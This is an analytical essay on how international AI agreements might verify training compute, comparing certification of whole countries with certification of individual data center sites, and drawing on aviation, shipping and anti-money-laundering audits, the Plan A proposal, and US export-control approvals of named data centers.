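# Verifying compute use at individual AI training sites under national compliance regimes

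## What would be verified, and at what level

Training a large AI model takes so much computation, or compute, that only data centers with thousands of specialized chips can supply it. Researchers have proposed international agreements under which states would limit the largest training runs, or at least report them to one another, but none is in force. Anyone who drafts such an agreement will have to decide what a certificate of compliance covers. It could cover a country, because its laws and regulators hold every company on its territory to the limit (jurisdictional certification), or a single data center, because somebody has checked what the chips there computed. The agreement could also require both.

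The choice matters because states are unlikely to sign an agreement they cannot check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) argues that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can hinge on how well each state can tell whether the others comply. Even on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, it concludes that states could, with serious effort, verify rules on AI development in data centers within a few years. This forecast depends on equipment and institutions that nobody has built yet.

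Compute is the usual candidate for verification, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives mostly physical reasons for choosing it. Chips need buildings and electricity, which makes them easier to find than data or algorithms. A verifier can count them, and nobody can copy them like files. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. By contrast, methods for examining the inside of a trained model are not yet good enough to prove anything reliable about it to an outsider.

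### The run, the site and the parties around them

A training run is the whole calculation that produces or updates one model. The computer works through training data and, step by step, adjusts the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. A single chip would need centuries for a large run, so the developer splits the work among many chips. Each chip takes a share of the data or a part of the model, and at every step the chips exchange results over a very fast network. This exchange is the main reason developers like to have their chips in one place.

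A training run does not have to stay at one training site, meaning a data center campus with enough AI chips for a large run or a substantial part of one. The developer periodically saves a copy of the partly trained model, known as a checkpoint, and can load it onto chips elsewhere and continue training. Two campuses with good enough links can also work on the same run at the same time. A site may therefore hold all of a run or only part of it, and may also serve dozens of other customers in the same week.

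The operator is the company that runs the site, and the developer is the company that trains the model there. Sometimes one firm is both. Suppose a developer in Paris rents chips from an operator based in Texas for a training run that needs 1.2×10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps). The developer does the first 7×10^24 FLOP at the operator's campus in Malaysia, then moves a checkpoint to the operator's campus in Brazil and does the remaining 5×10^24 there. If the agreement sets its limit at 10^25 FLOP, the run exceeds it, although the compute used at each campus is below the limit.

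| Level | In the example | What records at this level can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The Paris company | The models it trained and the compute it reports for each | Whether it rented chips that it did not report |
| Operator | The Texas company | Which customers rented how many chips, and for how long | What the customers computed, and what they rented from other operators |
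| Training run | 1.2×10^25 FLOP in two parts | Whether one model crossed the limit | Every other run |
| Site | The Malaysian campus | The chips present and the hours they worked | The part of the run in Brazil |
| Host state | Malaysia, then Brazil | The sites known to the government and the rules that bind them | Work that the same developer does abroad |

A treaty is hard to draft because the limit applies to a training run, inspectors can only visit sites, and only states can sign. Someone must also decide whether to attribute the 1.2×10^25 FLOP to France, the United States, Malaysia or Brazil.

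On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centers in third countries. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rules require licences for shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempt companies headquartered in the United States. The rules treat the remote user's nationality, the operator's home country and the data center's location as separate factors. These export controls regulate who may use the chips, but they do not establish how much computation anyone performed.

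The UN board describes a reporting scheme that uses the separation between developers and compute providers. A developer would notify its host government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would check for that notification before supplying large-scale capacity. A run would then go unreported only if both companies failed to do their part or colluded. The board also notes that a developer could get around a system tied to location by renting chips in another jurisdiction.

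### How much compute a site can supply

The arithmetic for any site, or any part of one, is short:

**compute in FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds**

Peak FLOP/s is the maximum rate at which a chip can perform floating-point operations. Utilisation is the fraction of that rate that a training run achieves. It falls well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

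A site with 100,000 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, running at 40% utilisation performs 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4×10^19 FLOP/s. To reach 10^25 FLOP, it needs 10^25 ÷ (4×10^19) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days.

The figure of 10^25 FLOP is only an example, familiar from the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold applies to models and has no direct meaning for a site. The site above performs about 1.3×10^27 FLOP in a year, more than a hundred times the threshold, and could do so for hundreds of customers, none of whom trains a model anywhere near it. An agreement might well set a higher number, because the UN board estimates that training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade, and at that rate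 a fixed limit quickly becomes outdated.

At 2.9 days per run, a site could complete ten runs between an inspector's monthly visits, so counting the chips during a visit cannot establish what the site did in between. Smaller sites matter too. The run takes 29 days with 10,000 of the same chips, and a little over nine months with 1,000, a delay that someone trying to avoid detection might accept.

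Some of the four terms in the formula are easier to check than others. An inspector can count the chips and look up their peak speed on the manufacturer's data sheet, although that speed depends on the precision of the numbers in use, and many chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The length of the run and the utilisation are harder to check, because the evidence for both comes from the operator's logs or from instruments that somebody has to install and trust. An operator who reports 20% utilisation when the true figure is 40% has hidden half the compute, and counting the chips would not reveal it. A verifier who knew nothing about utilisation could still calculate an upper limit by assuming 100%, at which the site would perform 10^20 FLOP/s and reach 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours. This limit would not understate the site's compute, but it cannot distinguish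 a site that trained one enormous model from a site that answered chatbot queries all month.

### What it means to check a site

Verification means checking whether a party followed a rule, using evidence that does not depend on that party's own word. The party that has to show compliance is the prover, and the party that checks is the verifier. In the Malaysian example, the prover might be the operator, the developer or the Malaysian government, depending on which of them made the promise.

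A certificate is a recognised body's formal statement, made at the end of the process, that a site, company or country met a stated standard over a stated period. It is only as reliable as the checking behind it, and a body can issue one after very little checking.

In computer security, an attestation is a cryptographically signed statement from a piece of hardware or software about its identity, location, configuration or the work it did. A chip might attest, for instance, that it has a given serial number and that it ran a given program. The UN board uses the verb more loosely when it describes verification as the ability of one party to "attest to the actions of another party".

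Inspection involves people at the site opening racks and reading labels. Monitoring is continuous or repeated measurement by on-site or remote instruments, such as a meter on the power supply. Each fills gaps left by the other, since inspectors can notice a second hall that no meter covers, and a meter keeps running after the inspectors leave.

All of these methods produce evidence about a declaration. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the party should have declared. Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency use the same terms for what states tell them about their nuclear material.

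Suppose Malaysia declares one site with 100,000 chips and a list of the month's runs. Inspectors count the chips, compare the list with the logs, and find that everything agrees. They now have good evidence that the declaration is correct. But if there is an undeclared second campus two hundred kilometres away, the declaration is incomplete, and no further work at the first campus will reveal that.

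Completeness is also a problem within a site, but a more limited one. A campus with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. The operator has to account for all of them as training, other work or idle time, so omitting a run from the list leaves some hours unexplained. There is no such total for a country unless somebody already knows how many chips it has. The case for site-level certificates therefore looks stronger when the concern is false statements about known sites than when it is sites nobody knows about. A certificate for a whole country is at least supposed to cover unknown sites, though it is unclear whether anyone can show with evidence that it does.

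### The position in December 2026

Existing binding rules apply mainly to developers. The EU's duties for models above 10^25 FLOP apply to the company that provides the model, wherever the chips were located. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 also applies to developers, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The UN board notes that the EU, the United States and China all have legislation or initiatives under which oversight bodies conduct audits, and that these rely on developers' reports about themselves. In the board's view, such reports do not replace outside verification.

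In the United States, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and OpenAI also signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the full text in his newsletter, thezvi. Each company commits to internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a committee of the board of directors to oversee the rest. Asked by a reporter whether the accord was binding, President Trump said he thought it was "morally binding". Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, citing Reuters, reports that the companies have since agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by 31 December 2026 and to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027.

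An outside auditor is an improvement on self-reporting, but the auditor examines the company's control over how its models behave. The accord does not require companies to report chips or compute, or to open a data center to anyone. Mowshowitz also observed that Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not visibly sign. Both are very large providers of rented data center capacity, so data center operators are poorly represented in the accord.

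American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The next exchange was to take place "by" November according to the American text and "in" November according to the Chinese one. Neither quoted passage mentions limits on training or access to sites.

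After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. That understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

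The next round of the dialogue was scheduled for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report. There is no news coverage through the end of the month showing whether the round took place or what came of it, so its outcome must be treated as unknown. The expected agenda was modest in any case. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary that draws on people close to the talks, listed a shared grading of AI risks, rules for notifying each other of incidents, and a place for AI in wider exchanges that would include more countries. It also raised the question of what should happen to a side that fails to report an incident, but it did not list inspection.

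No treaty gives one state's inspectors the right to enter another state's data centers and check their compute use. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He said this before the Shenzhen meeting, but the guardrails Trump announced on his return to Washington are still too vague to count as evidence against Chan's prediction.

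## The case for certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify state jurisdictions, "not firms or AI projects". Nobody has set up such a body. The paper covers safety rules for advanced AI in general and mentions a cap on training compute only in a footnote, as one rule that states could adopt. Using the scheme for a compute agreement would therefore mean adapting it. In the example of the Paris developer, the IAIO would decide whether to certify Malaysia and Brazil, and its staff would not normally enter the campus in either country.

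### How the certificate would work

The process starts with standards. The IAIO and national regulators would agree on minimum requirements, and each state would write them into its own law in whatever form suited it. Trager and colleagues sketch a version with three kinds of licence:

- **Models.** A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than, say, 10^24 FLOP. It would have to tell the national regulator in advance which data, hardware and training procedure it planned to use.
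- **Developers.** A company that trains models above a set amount of compute would need a licence of its own, which would depend on its security and its past conduct.
- **Data centers and their operators.** Above roughly 1,000 chips, an operator could not rent capacity to unlicensed developers. It would have to account for every chip it bought and report customers who train the most advanced models.

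Both numbers are illustrations, but they are fairly consistent with each other. It takes 1,000 of the chips assumed earlier 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and it takes a campus with 100,000 of them about seven hours.

Under this scheme, national regulators would still have to check individual sites and be able to confirm that a licensed project ran on the hardware the developer had named. The paper refers to other research for the method, so certifying countries passes this technical problem to domestic inspectors without solving it.

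The IAIO would then audit whether the state has written the standards into its law and can reliably enforce them. Auditors would probably also assess results, such as whether regulators actually find and punish violations. A state would keep its certificate only while it complies.

Certified states would admit an AI product only if every country in its supply chain had a certificate, and they could also stop selling AI chips to uncertified countries. If Malaysia lost its certificate, the Paris company could not sell its model in certified markets, even though it had done part of the training in Brazil. The Malaysian campus would also have trouble replacing its chips.

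Trager and colleagues add the option of making these trade bans a condition of certification. States usually hope that others will bear the cost of punishing a violator. Under this rule, a state that kept trading with the violator would put its own certificate at risk, so states could avoid enforcement only by acting together. Trager and colleagues concede that such an agreement is harder to launch and that if a key market left, a cascade of others could follow. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests starting with a few major players, whose trade rules would then draw in the rest.

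### Three bodies that already audit states

The proposal draws on civil aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering efforts. In all three, an international body examines governments, but others impose most of the penalties.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines, airports and air traffic control. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* describes how auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. The state's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer.

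ICAO publishes the results and leaves other governments to act on them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own assessments against ICAO's standards. According to an FAA order, the agency began to develop this programme after a foreign airline's accident in New York in 1990, and from the start it assessed aviation authorities instead of individual airlines. Countries that meet the standards are in Category 1, and those that do not are in Category 2. When the FAA moved Costa Rica to Category 2, every Costa Rican airline lost the right to start new routes to the United States, although existing routes could continue, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. A rating applies only to flights to and from the United States and to flights that carry an American airline's code, according to the FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022).

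Two-thirds of the authorities had deficiencies when the FAA first assessed them, and by 2022, 90% of rated countries were in Category 1, according to the FAA (2022). These figures suggest improvement, but they do not describe the same group because the FAA drops inactive countries from its list. ICAO's own averages are lower and show where the problems are.

| Part of the state's oversight | Average score 2014 (%) | Average score 2024 (%) |
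|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Licensing and approvals | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Surveillance of licence holders | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Resolution of safety issues | 55.1 | 57.1 |

States do best at passing laws and worst at getting known problems fixed, where ten years of audits have raised scores by only two points. In Western and Central Africa, 2024 scores averaged 82.6% for the law and 35.7% for getting problems fixed. Across 89 repeat audits, scores rose in 50 and fell in 39. Fatal accidents have become rarer since the audits began in 1999, but ICAO attributes this to both the audits and other causes, including better technology.

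In shipping, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits how effectively states carry out its conventions. Its *Member State Audit Scheme* began as a voluntary programme in 2006 and became a treaty obligation in January 2016. The IMO has no power to punish, but other countries' ports can refuse, detain or delay ships connected with a state that does badly, which Trager and colleagues consider a strong incentive. The first mandatory cycle, now complete, covered 168 states, or 94% of the IMO's members. It took about ten years, and the number of states audited does not show how many of them enforce the rules well. The next cycle, from July 2027, will add continuous monitoring.

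The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It checks a country's laws against 40 recommendations and separately judges whether the country's system achieves 11 defined outcomes. Countries with serious weaknesses go on one of two public lists. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), the June edition of what bankers call the grey list, names 22 jurisdictions, including Bulgaria, Kuwait, Monaco and Vietnam. FATF's *grey list* (2026) explains that each has committed to fix its deficiencies within an agreed time. The black list covers worse cases. In October 2025 these were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, according to Legality Simplified's *FATF Updates List of High-Risk and Monitored Jurisdictions*.

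Grey-listing carries no automatic sanction, and the FATF does not ask banks to apply enhanced checks to customers from grey-listed countries. But the Securities Commission of The Bahamas encourages the firms it regulates to consider the list when they assess risk (*Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2026). Listing therefore harms a country through many separate decisions by foreign regulators and banks. Countries can also get off the list. In June 2026 the FATF removed Algeria and Namibia after they had dealt with their deficiencies, and added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina (New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs, *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring*, 2026).

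Trager and colleagues cite a rise in the share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations, from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. They add that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure, so the figures are better evidence that states respond to FATF pressure than that laundering has declined.

### The argument and its premises

The paper does not set out a formal argument, but its case for certifying countries comes down to four premises:

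1. Only states can compel companies and punish them.
2. States resist foreign authority over their companies.
3. A small international body cannot inspect every project.
4. Trade penalties fall naturally on countries.

Only a state can withdraw a company's legal permission to operate, seize its records or prosecute its directors, but an international body can examine the company's sites without these powers. The IAIO, for example, would monitor companies directly for any state that asked, and their home governments would impose the penalties.

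ICAO's scores also show that states with the power to punish do not always use it. Trager and colleagues' auditors would assess enforcement as well as law, which partly answers this objection, but average performance is a poor guide to compute. If one question in 700 concerns a certain campus, a wrong answer lowers the state's score by about 0.14 points, yet that campus might host the world's largest training run. ICAO handles the equivalent problem by flagging significant safety concerns separately from the score, and an AI body would need to do something similar.

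The claim about foreign authority seems to me the most secure of the four in fact, though

 it also weakens the certificate. Leading AI states have more to hide from one another than they do in aviation, and Trager and colleagues expect that an international body with access to the most advanced companies would probably spread their techniques. Their answer is to let domestic agencies act as a "firewall": the national regulator sees the company's secrets, and the IAIO sees only the regulator.

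The same firewall also keeps evidence from auditors. An auditor who wants to know whether Malaysia's regulator catches false reports has to read some of its case files or repeat a few of its checks on site. The more Malaysia withholds, the more its certificate depends on its own word. Hans Blix, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said people would put less trust in an elevator's inspection notice if the building's owner had done the inspection. The paper quotes him in support of its optional monitoring service. It also predicts that the states with the most advanced companies will run their own oversight, so the outside inspectors would mostly visit countries with smaller AI industries.

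Capacity is a constraint. ICAO carried out almost 100 audits and other activities in three years, and a poster by ICAO (2025) lists 123 auditors across six technical areas, some of them counted more than once. A body of that size could not follow every flight or every AI project. It might manage the largest training sites, because there are far fewer campuses with 100,000 chips than data centers with 1,000. How much capacity limits site monitoring therefore depends on where the agreement sets its threshold. Auditing states instead can be slow. The IMO took ten years to complete one round of audits, and in that time a 100,000-chip campus could complete more than 1,200 runs of 10^25 FLOP with only the domestic regulator watching.

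Trade penalties suit countries in some respects. Customs officers know where a shipment of chips is going, and treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their intended effects, according to a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others that Trager and colleagues cite. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods.

A penalty on a whole country also punishes the operators who complied. Suppose Malaysia has ten licensed campuses and its regulator misses a violation at one of them. If the IAIO withdraws the country's certificate, the other nine lose their markets, just as every Costa Rican airline lost the chance of new American routes. If the IAIO leaves the certificate in place, it is certifying a country with a known violation. The threat of withdrawal gives the nine compliant operators a reason to demand strict enforcement, but it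 also gives the government a reason to keep quiet about what it finds. Milder measures would help, such as a grey list or a freeze on new chip imports while existing business continues.

This could be a matter of World Trade Organization law as well as fairness. A trade restriction may have to pass a necessity test, which depends partly on whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think that controls based on agreed international standards would probably pass. A country whose compliant campuses had lost their markets could respond that certifying them individually is a less restrictive alternative, provided that someone can do it reliably.

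### When the state sponsors the training

All of this assumes that the government is independent of the companies it oversees. A government that pays for a training run, owns the developer or wants the model for its army has an interest in the result, so its regulator is not independent. State-issued certificates for diamonds and timber have the same problem.

Trager and colleagues avoid part of the problem by limiting their proposal to civilian AI, which they define as all AI except what is built under the state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They chose this scope partly because companies were producing most of the leading models. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, while the US government invested about $3 billion. They also argue that civilian rules should not have to wait for arms control, which is slow and often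 fails, and that experience with civilian monitoring could later help with military agreements.

These are good reasons for starting with civilian AI, but the restriction leaves out the runs that rival states would probably worry about most. It also leaves a gap in civilian oversight, because a commercial model developed with heavy state support counts as civilian and is supervised by the same government that supports it. The paper's proposed remedies are optional. The IAIO could track who owns AI chips and where they are, to check what governments report. States could run their own assessments of other countries, as the FAA does, or make trade conditional on outside monitoring of companies. According to the paper, this last step would be controversial and could make the IAIO's certificate less valuable.

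Civilian work is also hard to separate from military work inside a data center, because the same chips can train a commercial model one week and a military one the next. If the Malaysian campus did both, the government could exempt any run by calling it military, and a regulator's report on the civilian runs would leave part of the site's 72 million monthly chip-hours unexplained.

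## The case for certifying individual sites

Under a national certificate, every Malaysian operator's certification depends on the Malaysian government's performance. Site certificates would allow the Malaysian campus in the example to qualify even if its neighbour did not. The campus in Brazil could also qualify, regardless of what auditors thought of the Brazilian regulator.

No published work appears to defend site certificates as a full substitute for certifying countries, so the case for them has to draw on sources produced for other purposes. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives figures on the size of the leading systems. Plan A, a policy scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, would put AI chips in data centers open to a rival state's auditors. An American export programme from 2024 provides official wording for approving named data centers. All of these still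 leave much to governments, and other proposals leave them more. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a coalition of states led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training.

### A few very large sites

Inspecting sites individually is practical only if there are not too many of them. The largest training runs need machines that few companies can afford. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the leading systems have more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars in hardware and draw as much power as a medium-sized city. Such a machine is too large for an ordinary office building, and the power company, builders and chip supplier all know its address.

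The argument gets stronger over time for the largest runs, because growth in training compute makes small sites too slow for them. Training compute for the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, mainly because developers used larger machines. A site with 10,000 of the chips assumed earlier needs 29 days for a run of 10^25 FLOP. If that were this year's largest run and growth continued at the same rate, next year's largest run would take the site four months and the following year's would take sixteen.

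These sites will still need certificates if the agreement keeps its limit at 10^25 FLOP, because a run of that size will still take them 29 days. Safety may nevertheless require a fixed limit. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a contributor to the plan warns that better chips and algorithms may one day let academic-grade hardware train models that now require a city-sized data center. More sites would then need certificates each year, and checking them individually would become less and less practical.

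Public sources also list only some of today's sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that its dataset captures only 10–20% of existing systems, though it contains more than 500, each with at least 1% of the leading system's performance when it first became operational. Researchers who map data centers from news reports and satellite images find the largest ones first and can easily miss sites below about 100 megawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, a 100-megawatt site can power about 71,000 chips and reach 10^25 FLOP in four days. Whether inspectors could find such a site if nobody declared it is a separate problem.

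Compute is also less concentrated among developers than the size of the buildings might suggest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, points out that much of the world's AI compute is used outside the top AI laboratories. Many sites that could train a frontier model are therefore doing something else, such as serving customers or training smaller models. An agreement would have to specify whether an operator needs a certificate for every site that could carry out a large run or only for those that do. The second rule would cover fewer sites, but an operator could avoid certification by denying that a site trains anything large.

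The balance may shift. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At those rates, OpenAI's share would rise by about a third each year. This trend is short, though, and it describes the companies using the chips, which may rent them across many campuses.

### Evidence in one place

Auditors who assess a country mostly examine documents, such as laws, staffing plans, case files and the regulator's reports on its own visits. At a site, they can also inspect the chips and their serial numbers, the power meters in the halls, and the operator's delivery notes, job logs and customer bills. These records should agree with one another and with the site's total chip-hours, so an operator hiding a training run would have to falsify several kinds of record consistently.

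Regulators can gather some evidence without entering a site. Company publications alone are not a reliable guide to data center construction, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which recommends satellite images as one independent check for future AI agreements. An image can show a new hall that the operator left out of its declaration, but not which customer used the chips in an existing hall.

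Every site has physical evidence, but how far its records can prove what its chips computed is a separate technical question. A data center that outsiders can fully check has yet to be built. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, recommends that a consortium of government and industry coordinate "the construction of a fully verifiable data center".

### When the host state cannot or will not enforce the rules

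Suppose Malaysia has a good law but only four inspectors. The aviation audits suggest this is common, since states score better on their laws than on their staffing. If Malaysia failed its audit for lack of staff, a national scheme would exclude even a well-run campus whose owner was willing to be inspected. With site certificates, the owner could invite an outside body to inspect the campus and qualify without waiting for the government to hire more inspectors. This would help countries that host one or two large campuses and have little reason to build a whole licensing system for them.

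Certifying a site is harder if its government refuses to join the agreement. If Brazil stayed out but tolerated foreign inspectors, the campus there could still earn a certificate, and its owner would have a commercial reason to seek one. But a government that objected could deny the inspectors visas, forbid the operator to disclose its records, or order a secret training run and threaten staff to keep them silent.

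Inspectors would notice if they lost access, and could withdraw the certificate. Quiet coercion is more dangerous because the visits would continue and the certificate would stay in force. A site certificate can therefore make up for a weak host state, and perhaps for an indifferent one, but it offers little protection against one that wants a forbidden training run to happen.

Operators would choose whether to apply. Those who expect to pass have the most reason to apply, and a developer with something to hide can rent compute from operators who did not. For site certificates to restrict anything, customers, chip suppliers or governments have to treat uncertified sites worse.

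### What suspension would achieve

If sites were certified individually, auditors could suspend one of Malaysia's ten licensed campuses for a violation while the other nine kept operating. The Malaysian government would also have less reason to conceal its own inspectors' findings, because it would lose only the offending campus, rather than the whole industry, by reporting a violation.

Certifying sites individually has drawbacks. The nine other operators no longer have a stake in the tenth one's conduct, so they lose their reason to press for strict enforcement. The offender may also lose little, because the Paris developer can save a checkpoint and continue training at another certified campus, perhaps one that belongs to the same Texas operator. Unless the suspension also applies to the operator or the developer, it may only move the training to another site.

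The effect of suspension depends on what the site loses. If suspension only blocks deliveries of new chips, the 100,000 chips already in Malaysia keep working, and the site would fall behind only gradually, as the largest training runs came to need more computing power than it had. If customers also have to leave, the owner loses revenue at once, but a state that wanted the chips for its own project might welcome the free capacity. Suspension would halt computing at the site immediately only if there were a way to stop installed chips, which Plan A includes.

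### Plan A and its whitesites

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, previously published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human ability, ends in disaster. The group presents its new scenario, *AI 2040*, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group gives this plan, called Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

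The plan assumes that the two governments do not trust each other. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centers, which Astral Codex Ten calls "whitesites". Each side could send auditors to the other's whitesites to check that monitoring equipment was in place and that nobody had tampered with it. Other auditors at the chip factories would confirm that new chips also went to whitesites. The plan estimates that the governments would locate almost every chip, but this depends on how well they can find undeclared sites. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready. The blog's author has recommended grants to organisations that are developing it.

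In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which answers critics who see the plan as a surveillance scheme, the duties follow the chips from the factory to their use:

- Chip factories register with the government and accept inspections.
- Companies that buy the chips, such as Google, also register and accept inspections, and they need permission to resell.
- Data centers that host the chips register, accept inspections and have to be very secure against cyberattack.
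- Data centers that train AI publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database. Somebody must also be able to prove that they run the code they claim to run.

Kokotajlo asks for more disclosure than this in the 80,000 Hours interview. He wants companies to publish essentially everything about how they train models, including the architecture, the training methods and the techniques for making models behave as intended. Data centers that serve customers would keep those customers' conversations private. Disclosing the size of each run would be enough to enforce a limit on compute, if somebody could confirm it. Publishing the methods serves other aims of the plan, such as faster safety research and a smaller gap between the leading company and the rest, but it would make a whitesite much harder for a developer to accept.

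Training also has to be kept out of the sites that serve customers. The same chips can do both, so an operator could describe a training campus as a customer-service site and escape the duty to publish. Auditors would have to check private sites at least closely enough to rule out training.

The direct costs look modest beside the price of the chips. Kokotajlo's team expects the first monitoring hardware to cost single-digit billions of dollars in total and to add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center, or $5 million to $50 million for a $5 billion campus. These are estimates for equipment that nobody has installed at this scale.

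Plan A also covers installed chips, which would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt their work at any time. Cruder kill switches could serve until the software was ready. In principle, a government could use such a switch to shut down one offending site and spare the others, but the main purpose of the switches is to disable the compute that each side had added since signing if the agreement collapsed, so that neither could use it to race ahead.

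Another proposal is to build new data centers in third countries. In Kokotajlo's example, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada, where the rival could destroy the sites without bloodshed and without starting a world war. A Mongolian whitesite would qualify because of the American and Chinese checks on it, and the quality of Mongolia's own AI regulator would hardly matter. This is the closest Plan A comes to certifying a site independently of its host state, although the site would exist only because two much stronger states had agreed to it.

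Other parts of the plan depend heavily on national governments. Each government would regulate its own companies and the others would verify the results, with no global regulator above them. Plan A thus supports the claim that outsiders should inspect individual sites, but not the idea that site certificates could replace agreements between states. A whitesite in China would do little to reassure the US government if China kept a large stock of chips elsewhere.

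The plan is also vague about the standard a site has to meet. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum GreaterWrong, calls Plan A only half of a deal because it describes in detail how to make compute visible and what each side could destroy, but barely explains how the governments would decide which uses of compute to allow. In one episode of the scenario, Chinese regulators consider a new training method safe, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents settle the dispute through bargaining and threats. The critic doubts that a state would expose its economy to a rival's kill switch on those terms.

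A member of the project replied that the team had debated how much structure to prescribe. He argued that transparency and a credible threat would improve on the present situation even if disputes were left to case-by-case bargaining, and said the team would welcome a better procedure. That may be a fair defence of the plan as a whole, but a certificate needs a standard set before the inspection. An inspector who finds a run of 2×10^25 FLOP at a whitesite can report it, but without an agreed limit and a body that applies it, the inspector cannot call the run a violation or certify that the site complies.

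### American approval of named data centers

The closest equivalent to a site certificate in existing law comes from US export controls. Sellers of advanced AI chips need a US licence to ship them to many countries. In October 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a faster route, the Data Center Validated End User programme. Its final rule, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), allowed approved companies to receive chips for specific data centers without a separate licence for each shipment. The programme was open to sites in any country where importing such chips required a US licence, except countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

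Approval would work like this:

1. **Application.** The company lists its current and potential customers and any ties to organisations on US blacklists. It describes who can enter the halls and log in to the machines, how it protects its network, and how much compute its various uses require.
2. **Host government.** The government of the country where the site stands contacts the Commerce and State Departments and gives assurances that the technology will be safe and secure there.
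3. **Decision.** A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy reviews the company and also considers the host country's own export controls. An approval letter states which items the company may receive and on what conditions.
4. **Reports.** Every six months the company reports its chip inventory, when the chips arrived, how it is using its compute, and who its customers are and what they use.
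5. **Reviews.** US officials may examine the records, including on site. The government can revise, suspend or revoke an approval, in whole or in part.

The approval is tied to a place as well as to a company. Within a country, an approved user may move chips only to another of its own approved locations. Approval in one country does not carry over to another, so the Texas operator would have needed separate approvals for Malaysia and Brazil. BIS also announced that it would list each approved data center by name and location in its export regulations, so anyone could check whether a site had qualified.

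BIS expected about ten applications. It had approved no data centers at the start, because companies could only then begin to apply, and it appears to have approved none before it rewrote the programme in January 2025. The 2024 rule is therefore good evidence of what a government is prepared to demand of a site, but not of how operators behaved under those demands.

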